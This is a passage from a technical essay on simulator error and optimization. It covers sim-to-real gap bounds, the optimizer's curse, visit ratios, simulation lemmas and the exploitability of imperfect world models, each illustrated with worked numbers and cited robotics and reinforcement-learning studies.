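Engineers may have only old measurements, taken under conditions that do not follow the distribution in use. Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification for Legacy Data Observations of Lipschitz Functions*, combine such data with an assumed Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change:

|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|

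If there are several inputs, each has its own constant. The data and the constants together limit the output everywhere, and the analyst then computes the highest failure probability consistent with these limits and the mean.

For example, a system might have one input between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a mean output of 0.5, and fail when its output is 0 or below. If the only measurement is an output of 0.50 at x = 0.5, the output could fall to 0 at one end of the input range and rise to 1 at the other, and the system could fail half of the time. If the measurement were 0.51, the output could not fall below 0.01 anywhere, so failure would be impossible.

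The result is equally sensitive to the assumed constant. If the true constant were 1.1, the measurement of 0.51 would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 53 percent.

More data do not necessarily tighten the bound. In Sullivan and colleagues' main example, 2 of the 32 measurements determine the bound, and deleting the other 30 would not change it.

The method also applies to a simulator's error, with G − F in place of G. In the drag example from the first section, the discrepancy between 4 and 6 m/s rises by at most 7c for each additional metre per second. Using 7c as the Lipschitz constant would give an upper bound of 6c + 44 × 7c = 314c on the discrepancy at 50 m/s. The actual discrepancy there is 2,250c, with a slope of 95c. Measurements can't show that an assumed constant is large enough, though they can show that it is too small.

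### The largest gap in N random tests

A robot's designers may want to bound the simulation gap, the distance between what the simulator predicts and what the real robot does from the same state and input. With that bound, they can add that much uncertainty to the simulator and look for a controller that still works.

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, draw N random pairs of a state and an input. They run the real robot for one step from each pair and record the largest gap between the simulated and real results. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new random draw has a probability of at least 1 − ε of producing a gap no larger than the recorded one.

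The reasoning is the same as for the braking tests. If more than a fraction ε of all possible draws had a larger gap than the recorded maximum, all N draws must have missed that fraction, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N. For example, 459 draws give 99 percent coverage at 99 percent confidence. The required number of draws does not depend on how many inputs the robot has or how good the simulator is, although a poor simulator produces a larger gap.

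The 99 percent confidence refers to the 459 draws, and the 99 percent coverage refers to one further draw from the same distribution, so the bound may not hold in every state. A region of states that makes up 0.1 percent of the distribution has a 63 percent chance of not appearing in 459 draws, and the gap there could be any size. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other distributions, so 459 speeds drawn between 4 and 6 m/s would give no bound on the drag error at 50 m/s.

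### Two tests on real robots

Akella and colleagues tried this on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. In both cases, they compared the physical robot with a simulator that used a unicycle model, which moves a point forward and turns it as commanded.

For the wheeled robots, 600 draws gave a gap of 0.198, which covers a new draw with probability 99.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. For the four-legged robot, 100 draws gave 97 percent coverage at the same confidence. The 0.198 gap combines metres and radians and is large compared with one step of motion. In the unicycle model, a wheeled robot at top speed moves 0.007 metres and turns 0.10 radians per step.

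The team then added random disturbances up to the size of the gap to every simulated step and looked for controllers that could reach a goal without hitting obstacles in this noisier simulator. By the same formula, 300 random simulated runs gave a success probability of at least 99 percent at 95 percent confidence. They tried the chosen controllers on the hardware in 40 random scenarios for the wheeled robots and 10 for the four-legged one, and every run succeeded. These hardware runs alone show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 7 percent for the wheeled robots and 26 percent for the four-legged one.

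No theorem shows that the 99 percent from the noisy simulator also holds for the hardware. The gap covers one step from a randomly drawn state, but a run can last 200 steps, and the controller influences which states it passes through. Even if every state in the run followed the test distribution, a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding the gap at each step could add up to 100 percent over the run. Reducing the total to 1 percent, with 99 percent confidence, would take about 92,000 draws.

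The simulated disturbances are also independent from step to step, so they partly cancel. A real model-form error can push the robot the same way at every step, and early errors can grow later.

### A gap that depends on the state

A single bound on the gap must cover the states where the simulator is worst, so it is too pessimistic elsewhere. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) instead constructs a function γ(x, u) that bounds the gap separately for each state x and input u.

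Their March 2026 paper uses a high-fidelity simulator in place of reality. It compares a simple model of a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot, with a simulation in Gazebo, and a simple model of a pendulum with one in PyBullet. Like the a posteriori bounds, the result therefore covers the difference between two models, and it does not bound the gap between Gazebo and a real TurtleBot.

One method covers the state space with small balls. For every input, it runs the high-fidelity simulator 1,000 times from the centre of each ball, because the output is random, and averages the results. It then fits a function that lies above all the average gaps between the high-fidelity and approximate simulators. Finally, it adds one allowance for sampling error and another, calculated from Lipschitz constants, for states away from the centres.

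In 1,000 Gazebo runs from one starting point, a controller designed with an earlier gap function, which ignored the randomness, caused 44 collisions. A controller designed with the new function caused none, which puts its collision probability from that starting point in Gazebo below 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

Sangeerth and colleagues report a probability of 95.95 percent that their bound holds for the TurtleBot. Their proof gives this probability for each state and input separately, because the words "for all" are outside the probability statement. The bound could fail at a different state each time someone repeats the procedure, so the chance that it holds everywhere at once may be much lower. A controller needs it to hold wherever the robot goes. The bound also covers only the average next state, so a single run can fall outside it.

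The reported settings raise further doubts. They make the formula for the guarantee give about 57 percent instead of 95.95. Covering the TurtleBot's state space would take at least 4.9 million balls of the stated radius. At 1,000 runs for each combination of a ball and one of the 441 inputs, that is more than two trillion runs, but data collection took 8.7 hours on one desktop processor. Sangeerth and colleagues must have used far fewer states or a shortcut that they do not describe. They also estimate the Lipschitz constants and the variance of the simulator's output from data, although the theorem assumes that valid upper limits are known.

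### How the gap varies across scenarios

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the whole distribution of gaps, since the largest gap in a sample does not show whether large gaps are common. For every probability τ, the paper's curve gives a value that the gap in a new scenario should stay below with that probability.

In their main application, which is unusual for this subject, the simulators are four language models that imitate people answering a survey. The scenarios are 235 questions from the World Values Survey, and the human respondents' answers serve as the real-world data. The team converted the answers to each question to a scale from −1 to 1. The gap is the squared difference between the population's average answer and the average of 200 simulated answers.

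Only a sample of people answered, so the population's exact average is unknown. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for each question's average and use the largest gap compatible with it. Some of these inflated gaps will still be smaller than the true ones, so they read the curve at a higher percentage than the one they want.

Suppose each interval has a 50 percent chance of containing the true average. Among the 10 percent of questions with the largest true gaps, about half will have an inflated gap at least as large as the true one. So about 5 percent of all inflated gaps are at or above the cutoff for the largest 10 percent of true gaps. Reading the inflated curve at 95 percent therefore gives a safe upper bound for 90 percent of the true gaps. In the survey application, the average confidence level is about 87 percent, so the curve can be read closer to 90 percent.

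GPT-4o had the lowest and most stable curve, followed closely by GPT-5 mini, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 had much larger gaps on their worst questions. All four did better than uniformly random answers on more than 80 percent of the questions, but not on the hardest ones.

Like the theorem for the largest gap, this theorem has two levels of probability. With high confidence over the data, the curve is valid for a new random question at every percentage at once, apart from a correction that shrinks as the number of questions grows. With 235 questions and 95 percent confidence, the sharper version of the theorem still subtracts about 10.5 percentage points, after a further shift along the curve. A value for 95 percent is therefore guaranteed at only 84.5 percent, and no value is guaranteed above 89.5 percent. The main published curves leave out these corrections, so the theorem does not support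 their readings for the worst few percent of questions.

If Lin and colleagues knew the population's averages exactly, they could instead use the largest of the 235 gaps as the bound. They could then say with 95 percent confidence that the gap on a new question would fall within that bound with probability at least 98.7 percent, but the bound would give no information about the rest of the distribution.

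Both guarantees assume that the 235 questions and the new one are independent draws from the same source. The survey's designers chose their questions deliberately, so it is unclear what that source would be. A question about a new product would probably come from a different source, as would a question that someone picked because language models answer it badly.

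## What does an optimizer do to a bound that holds on average?

The bounds in the previous section apply to conditions that testers draw at random. An optimizer chooses conditions based on the simulator's output, so its choices depend on the simulator's errors. It tends to pick designs that the simulator overrates, and it can mostly visit states that the tests rarely reached. Either effect can make a correct average bound misleading.

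### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a simulator predicts the stopping distances of a car with 1,000 different brake designs. Its errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If all 1,000 designs have the same true stopping distance, the design with the shortest predicted distance is the one with the largest error in its favour. That error averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so the car will need about 0.65 metres more than predicted to stop.

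Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They show that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and vᵢ its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. Then

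μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first inequality holds because vₖ is the highest estimate, and the second because μₘ is the highest true value. The estimates do not affect which option is really best, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the surprise after choosing, therefore averages zero or less, and it averages zero only if the best option is certain to be chosen.

For equally good designs with independent normal errors, the expected error in the winner's favour grows with the number of designs.

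| Designs compared | Expected error in the winner's favour |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85s |
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

Going from 1,000 designs to a million adds only 1.7s, because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. If the simulator were usually accurate but occasionally hugely wrong, a longer search could add much more.

The effect is weaker when some designs really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper gives figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values differ by s, the best alternative has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54s. When they differ by 3s, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07s.

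Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing, which removes the bias if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a second, independent estimate of the chosen option is also unbiased. For a simulator, that second estimate has to come from a real test, because another run of the same program would repeat the model-form error.

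### When the errors are correlated

A simulator's errors are rarely independent, because the same equations produce every prediction. Suppose the errors of any two designs have correlation ρ. Each error consists of a shared part with variance ρs² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part shifts all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search can select only on the individual parts. This multiplies the figures in the table above by √(1 − ρ).

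With a correlation of 0.9, the expected error from selecting among 1,000 designs falls from 3.2s to 1.0s. The shared error, typically 0.95s in size, remains in the winner's score, but the search does not increase it.

More often, similar designs have similar errors and very different designs have unrelated ones. Under the Gaussian process described earlier, the errors at two conditions are almost unrelated if the conditions are at least 2ℓ apart. A search over one input with a range of 40ℓ therefore samples only about 20 unrelated errors, however finely it divides the range. The expected error in the winner's favour is then roughly 1.9s.

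With ten such inputs, there are about 20¹⁰, or 10 trillion, unrelated errors. If all the designs were equally good and a search found the highest-scoring one, its expected error would be about 7.4s. The average error could be the same in both cases, but extra inputs give the optimizer more errors to choose from.

These calculations assume that the errors average to zero, but model-form errors don't have to. The linear drag law overestimates the distance of every throw faster than 5 m/s, and the overestimate grows with speed.

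### Visiting states that the tests rarely reached

Suppose testers of the ball simulator draw 99 percent of their launch speeds from between 5 and 10 m/s and the rest from between 10 and 100 m/s. Up to 10 m/s, the simulator overestimates the distance by at most 31 metres, so the testers can truthfully report that its error is at most 31 metres on 99 percent of throws. An optimizer looking for the longest throw picks 100 m/s every time. At that speed the simulator overestimates the distance by 1,600 metres, so the bound fails on all of the optimizer's throws.

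The visit ratio R is an upper limit on how many times more often the optimized behaviour visits any set of states than the tests did. In general, if a bound fails on a fraction ε of the test distribution, the optimized behaviour can spend at most Rε of its time where the bound fails. For ε = 1 percent, the bound can fail up to 10 percent of the time at R = 10. At R = 100 it can fail all the time, so the test result gives no guarantee for the optimized behaviour.

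This is a worst case. A search unaffected by the simulator's errors might visit the bad states no more often than the tests did. But if the simulator overestimates scores in those states, maximizing the score tends to push the search toward them.

When an optimizer picks a single design from a continuous range, the visit ratio is infinite, because random tests have zero probability of drawing exactly that design. An average bound therefore can't limit that design's error without a further assumption, such as a limit on how fast the error changes between neighbouring designs.

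The ratio can also grow during a run. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a long corridor and the tests move it left or right at random. A policy that always moves right chooses that action twice as often as the tests do. But after 20 steps, the policy always has the robot 20 places to the right, while the random tests get it there in about one run in a million. If the robot's state depended only on its latest action, the ratio would stay at 2.

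### The same result in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy earns a reward at each step, and its score is the sum of its rewards. The usual theory multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The simulation lemma limits how far the score in a simulator can differ from the score in reality. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in this form:

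|real score − simulated score| ≤ V_max/(1 − γ) × average transition error

Here V_max is the highest possible score. The transition error in a state is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulator's probabilities for the next state and the real ones.

The lemma holds because the total error is a sum of one-step errors in states that the policy reaches in reality. If the policy takes its first t steps in reality and the rest in the simulator, its score is the simulated one at t = 0 and approaches the real one as t grows. Increasing t by one switches a single step from the simulator to reality, and that step starts from a state the policy reaches in reality. Before discounting, each switch changes the score by at most V_max times the transition error, and the discount weights sum to less than 1/(1 − γ).

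The lemma uses the average error over the states and actions that the new policy visits in reality, but engineers can measure the average error only over their own data. If the new policy visits each state-action pair at most R times as often as the data did, its average error is at most R times the measured average, and the lemma still gives a bound. If no such R exists, the measured average does not bound the difference in scores.

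For example, suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so scores are between 0 and 100. If the new policy visits states as often as they appear in the data, an average transition error of 0.0001 on the data limits the difference in scores to 1 point. At R = 100, the limit is 100 points, the whole range of possible scores.

Another version, given by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, limits how far the new policy can differ from the one that collected the data, instead of limiting the visit ratio. The limit is very strict when γ is 0.99. If the data-collecting policy chose between two actions with equal probability, the new policy could raise the probability of one of them only to 50.25 percent before this part of the bound reached 100 points. A useful policy would usually have to change by much more than that.

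Luo and colleagues also give the original lemma, which uses the largest transition error anywhere and so covers every policy. They note that this maximum is hard to achieve or assess in practice.

### Controllers evolved in 1995

Roboticists noticed these problems early. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey reported an experiment with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from simple physics and fitted it to measurements of the robot's wheels and sensors. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to develop neural-network controllers for avoiding obstacles or driving towards a lamp. The algorithm repeatedly copies, mutates and recombines the better controllers.

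The simulator approximated the random variation, or noise, in the robot's sensors and motors. The researchers set the noise to zero, to the level they had measured, or to twice that level, and did five runs for each noise level and task, 30 in all. They then loaded the evolved controllers onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

| Noise in the simulator | Average match, obstacle avoidance | Average match, light seeking |
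|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Five runs per group is a small sample, and the scores were subjective. The individual controllers are more informative, because Jakobi and colleagues worked out how some of them exploited the simulator.

One controller that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees each time, which took it around the simulated room indefinitely and earned a high score. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path and hit obstacles on the side where the network did not respond to them.

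Another controller relied on the simulator's excess noise. It steered with two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to drive it forwards. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings up at once, and the robot moved ahead. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Nothing in either case suggests a coding fault. The simulator worked as intended, and evolution found behaviour that depended on the difference between simulated and real noise.

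Since then, many roboticists have moved from evolution to reinforcement learning. They now often vary the simulator's physical parameters as well as its noise during training, or fit parts of the simulator to data from the real robot, but they still encounter the same problem. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) observe in *Crossing the Reality Gap* that solutions found in simulation often do not work well on the real device. Their transferability approach gives the optimizer a second score, which estimates how well simulation and reality agree for each solution.

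### Measuring simulation optimization bias

Domain randomization means training on many versions of a simulator, each with different masses, friction coefficients or delays. The optimizer can still exploit the particular versions it trains on. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the resulting simulation optimization bias.

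Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole distribution of simulators, and Jₙ(θ) its average over n simulators drawn from that distribution. Then

bias = average of [max Jₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

The bias is never negative because the policy with the highest J gets that score on average over the n simulators, and the policy that does best on those simulators scores at least as high on them. This is the optimizer's curse again, with policies as the options. Muratore and colleagues credit Hobbs and Hepenstal with proving a similar result for linear optimization problems in 1989. They also show that the bias shrinks or stays the same as the number of simulators increases.

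They illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who could be on Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible, choosing only how far to stretch the spring. With 30 random draws of the planet, the bias is about 0.91 metres. They interpret this as how much higher the flight will be in reality than predicted, but it is a lower limit on that expected difference. The formula compares the predicted height with the height under the best possible policy, and the policy chosen from the 30 draws cannot do better than that on average.

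The bias does not include errors that all the simulators share. If the simulators were versions of the ball simulator with different values of k, the bias could be close to zero while the predicted distance was hundreds of metres too long. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes reality lies within the distribution of simulators, which nobody can guarantee.

They also tested the policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Each policy ran 40 times on the first and 10 times on the second. Policies trained on a single simulator failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained on randomized simulators worked in most cases.

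This shows that success in one simulator can be a poor predictor of success on the real machine, but it does not isolate model-form error. Muratore and colleagues suggest that the ball policy may have failed because of an incorrect friction coefficient, which would be a parameter error. For the pole, they suspect effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear. A failure also does not prove that the policy exploited the simulator's errors, because a policy can be too fragile for the real machine without having gained anything from them.

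### A robot that throws as far as it can

A more recent project resembles the first section's search for the longest throw. In their 2025 paper *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues trained a 60-kilogram four-legged robot with an arm to throw, lift and drag objects. They replaced the usual reward for following a reference movement with rewards for the result, such as the distance of a throw, and they warn that such rewards are prone to exploitation.

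The motors in the robot's arm and legs are hard to model. Friction in their gears is nonlinear, and their response lags and depends on how they were moving before. A simulator that omits these effects can show the robot making movements that its motors can't produce. Varying the simulator's parameters helps only if someone has included the effects that matter.

Fey and colleagues instead recorded the real robot's joint positions and speeds and trained a neural network to add corrective torques to the simulated motors, so that the simulated joints moved like the real ones. They report that the robot's throwing, lifting and dragging transferred well from simulation to reality. But the network learned the correction from a limited set of recorded movements. If a new policy moves the joints in ways that are rare in those recordings, the visit ratio is high and the correction may be less accurate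 than it was on the recordings.

### Why many optimized designs work anyway

One reasonable objection is that engineers optimize designs in simulators all the time and many of the results work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was too pessimistic when he wrote in 1992 that it was "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues, who quote that passage, never saw a real robot behave in a way that bore no resemblance to the simulation, although they called the jittering light seeker totally useless.

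Optimized designs often work when the error changes slowly from one design to the next. Suppose a discus really flies 100 − 0.02x² metres, where x is the difference in degrees between its release angle and the best angle. A simulator adds an error that rises by 0.1 metres per degree. Its predicted distance is highest at x = 2.5, where the discus really flies 99.9 metres. The error shifts the chosen angle by 2.5 degrees but shortens the throw by only about 0.1 metres, because the real distance hardly changes near its maximum.

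Now suppose the simulator is exact except in a band 0.9 degrees wide, centred on x = 32, where its simplified airflow model adds 25 metres. If the possible angles extend 45 degrees either side of the best one, the simulator is exact for 99 percent of them. A search in steps of 5 degrees misses the band and picks the best angle, but a search in steps of 0.1 degrees finds the band and picks x = 31.6. The simulator predicts 105 metres there, but the discus flies 80.

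The finer search does worse in reality because it is better at finding the highest simulated score. A finer search would have done no harm with the gently sloping error. Search strength therefore matters most when the error has narrow peaks, which random tests are also likely to miss.

In reinforcement learning, the score also has to change smoothly with the state. Jiang shows that if a small change in the state can change the future score only slightly, small errors in the predicted next state cause only small errors in the score. Some standard linear control problems meet this condition, and the theory matches practice for them. A robot walking along a ledge does not, because a one-centimetre error can make it fall.

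A design can also work well in reality even when its predicted score is wrong. The ball simulator ranks launch speeds correctly, so its overestimates do no harm unless extra speed has a drawback.

Some of the successes come from weak or restricted searches. Each run by Jakobi and colleagues evaluated 1,000 controllers in about 11 hours of simulated driving. They also chose a robot that is easier to simulate than most. Rewards for following a reference movement keep a policy close to behaviour that engineers already understand, and Fey and colleagues had to deal with exploitation when they moved away from such rewards. A simulator's success with a restricted search is therefore only weak evidence that it will work with a stronger one.

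## Can a worst-case error bound keep an optimizer from being misled?

An average error bound can fail because the optimizer visits states that the tests rarely reached. A bound that holds in every state applies wherever the optimizer goes. But even if engineers have such a bound for a single step of the simulator (a later section covers where they could get one), small one-step errors can build up over a long run, so the engineers also need to know how wrong a policy's total score can be.

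### From one-step error to a wrong score

The total variation distance is half the transition error defined in the previous section. It is 0 if the simulator and the real system give every next state the same probability, and 1 if they have no possible next state in common. For example, if a real robot falls with probability 0.01 in some state and the simulated robot never falls there, the distance in that state is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

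Kearns and Singh's original simulation lemma (2002) uses this largest error, δ, instead of an average. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the simulator calculates them correctly, the error in any policy's score is at most γδ/(1 − γ)². One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the simulator can make an error at every step, and the other because a single wrong step can change all later rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is often far too high. The usual proof adds a new error of δ at every step, so after more than 1/δ steps it has misplaced more than 100 percent of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the probability that the real and simulated distributions share. Both runs start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. At least a fraction 1 − δ of it survives each step, which leaves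 at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. Only the remaining probability can earn different rewards, and those differ by at most 1. Multiplying by the discount γᵗ and summing over all steps gives

score error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Largest one-step error δ | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
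| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No smaller bound is possible without more information. In Lobel and Parr's example, the real system earns 1 at every step forever, while the simulated one has a probability δ at each step of moving to a state where it earns nothing more. The difference between their scores equals the bound.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count towards the score, and is 100 in the table. As long as the bound is small compared with the highest possible score, it grows with the square of the horizon, so planning ten times as far ahead while keeping the same bound requires a one-step error about a hundred times smaller.

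### How much the chosen policy can lose

Suppose every policy's simulated score is within B of its real score. The policy with the highest simulated score then scores at most B less in reality than predicted. The search may have passed over a policy that is better in reality, but that policy's simulated score is at most B below its real score. The selected policy's simulated score is at least as high, and its real score is at most B below its simulated score. The selected policy's real score is therefore at most 2B below that of the best policy.

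This limit doesn't depend on a visit ratio or on how many policies the optimizer compares, whereas the expected disappointment under the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options.

The factor of two can't be reduced by much. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks. In reality, it never breaks at setting 1 but breaks with probability 0.0002 per step at setting 2. The simulator uses 0.0001 for both, so δ is 0.0001 and the two settings get the same simulated score. With γ = 0.99, a search that happens to pick setting 2 gets a real score of 98.06 instead of 100, a loss of 1.94, which is just below the limit of 1.96.

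*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same argument to an agent that simulates several candidate actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. It adds that if the best candidate's true result is better than every other candidate's by more than 2B, the agent is certain to pick it.

### Why some rankings are almost always wrong

A designer might want the stronger guarantee that the simulator never ranks the worse of two policies higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is almost impossible. It calls two transition models exploitable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under one model and lower under the other.

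Unlike model exploitation, exploitability doesn't depend on what an optimizer chooses. Two models are exploitable if they rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no optimizer would ever choose either policy. The ball simulator has large errors but isn't exploitable on the set of launch speeds, because it ranks them correctly.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are always exploitable unless they are equivalent (they rank all the policies identically) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same score).

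The argument compares how the two scores respond to small changes in a policy. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Raising p by 0.01 adds 3 points both in reality and in the simulator. Raising q by 0.01 adds 1 point in reality and 2 in the simulator. Each change alone improves both scores, but raising p by 0.01 while lowering q by 0.02 adds 1 point in reality (3 − 2) and subtracts 1 in the simulator (3 − 4). The policies before and after this combined change are an inverted pair.

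The gradient of a score points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the two models' gradients point in different directions at some policy, some change to that policy raises one score and lowers the other. If the gradients point in the same direction at every policy, the two models rank all policies identically. To cover policies outside the open subset, the proof uses the fact that a score is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that are aligned throughout a small region are aligned everywhere.

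Searching only among good policies doesn't avoid the problem. A slight change in the action probabilities changes the score only slightly, so the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score also contains an open subset. The set of almost deterministic policies contains one too.

By definition, two models that aren't equivalent rank some pair of policies differently. Either they order the pair in opposite ways, which is an inversion, or one model scores the two policies equally and the other scores one higher. The theorem adds only that ties can't account for all the differences, so at least one pair must be inverted. This matters in practice because an error in the simulator can easily turn one model's gradient slightly away from the other's.

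A finite list of policies contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The researchers still say that exploitation persists in finite sets, but no inversion can occur in their example. Of its three policies, one earns a reward at every step, one never does, and one earns a reward in only one of two states, so every possible transition model ranks them in the same order. The bound B is also most useful for finite lists, because any two policies whose simulated scores differ by more than 2B are certain to be in the right order.

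### The safe horizon

Since small inversions are almost unavoidable, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also addresses when large ones are impossible. If π scores more than ε higher than π′ in reality, but π′ scores more than ε higher than π in the simulator, then the simulator's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. Such an inversion is therefore impossible if B is at most ε.

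Lobel and Parr's bound equals ε when the effective horizon h satisfies (h − 1)(h − ε) = ε/δ. The solution is the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

No pair of policies has an inversion larger than ε up to this horizon. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε is 10% of the highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
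| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 111,112 |

For a robot that chooses an action 50 times a second, 101 steps last two seconds. The last column is less strict because the highest possible score grows with the horizon, so one point is 9 percent of it at a horizon of 11 but 1 percent at a horizon of 101.

The formula describes the worst pair of models with a given δ, and most pairs have smaller inversions. The researchers give examples with three states and a highest possible score of 10. In one, δ is 0.81 and the largest inversion is 0.66, while the bound is 8.79. In another, δ is 0.64, but the largest inversion is 4.35 and the bound is 8.52. The one-step error is therefore a poor guide to the size of the inversion. Each policy in these examples is described by a single number, the probability of taking the first action, so a richer set of policies could contain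 larger inversions.

The researchers acknowledge that small, rare inversions are unlikely to be a safety problem. They assume finitely many states and actions, whereas positions and speeds vary continuously. The overlap argument behind the safe horizon extends to continuous states, but total variation distance is then a poor measure of error for many simulators.

### When every small error counts as total

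Many physical simulators are deterministic, so they predict a single next state instead of a spread of possible ones. If the real system is also deterministic, and a simulated ball lands 1 millimetre from the real one, the two distributions have no outcome in common. The total variation distance between them is then 1, the same as if the ball had landed a kilometre away. With δ = 1 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is two steps.

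Random disturbances make the distributions overlap, but this helps only a little. If both the real and the simulated position include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, an error of 1 millimetre gives a δ of about 0.04 and a safe horizon of six steps.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend instead the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic next states, it is the distance between them, so a prediction that is off by 1 millimetre has a Wasserstein error of 1 millimetre.

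### How distances grow

To bound a distance over many steps, we need to know how fast nearby states separate. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for one step, so that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after the same action. L is below 1 if nearby states draw together, as when a damped pendulum settles, and above 1 if they move apart, as with a pencil balanced on its tip.

Suppose the simulator's one-step error is at most Δ in every state. After one step, the simulated state is at most Δ from the real one. The second step multiplies this distance by at most L and adds a new error of at most Δ. After n steps, the distance is at most

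Δ(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For Δ = 0.001 and 50 steps, the limits are as follows.

| L | Largest distance after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00995 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 million |

The same one-step accuracy can therefore make a simulator excellent for one system and useless for another. Asadi and colleagues prove a version of this bound for random transitions and show that it is exact for some linear deterministic models. In their bound, L can be the smaller of the simulator's constant and the real system's, because the proof works with either.

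Their theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions. A policy reacts to the state, so once the simulated and real states differ, the actions differ as well. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the score error in this case for deterministic systems, provided that

γ L_f (1 + L_π) < 1

Here L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the present state and action, and L_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state. If γ is 0.99 and L_f is 1, then L_π must be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to the state. This is stricter than many real systems require, because the proof treats every reaction as pushing the two runs further apart, whereas a good controller usually brings them closer together. But the condition also shows that the growth rate depends partly on the policy, which the optimizer chooses.

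A small distance between states can still mean a large difference in score, as the robot on a ledge in the previous section showed. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds the error added at each step by the error in the reward plus the distance error times a Lipschitz constant for the future score, and the bound fails without such a constant.

The score can lack a gradient even in a system with no ledges. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that the score is guaranteed to change smoothly with the starting state only if nearby runs separate more slowly than the discount shrinks later rewards. For γ = 0.99, this means the distance between runs must grow by less than about 1 percent per step. If it grows faster, the score may be too jagged to have a gradient.

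In the simplest example, the policy multiplies the state by a constant at each step until the state reaches 1, where it stays. The cost of each step is the size of the state. With a multiplier of 1.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a run that starts at exactly 0 has a total discounted cost of 0, while a run that starts at one millionth has a total of at least 23 out of a possible 100. Starting a million times closer to 0 still gives a total of at least 5. Because the policy sets the multiplier, a search over policies also varies how sensitive the system is to small errors.

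### Impacts

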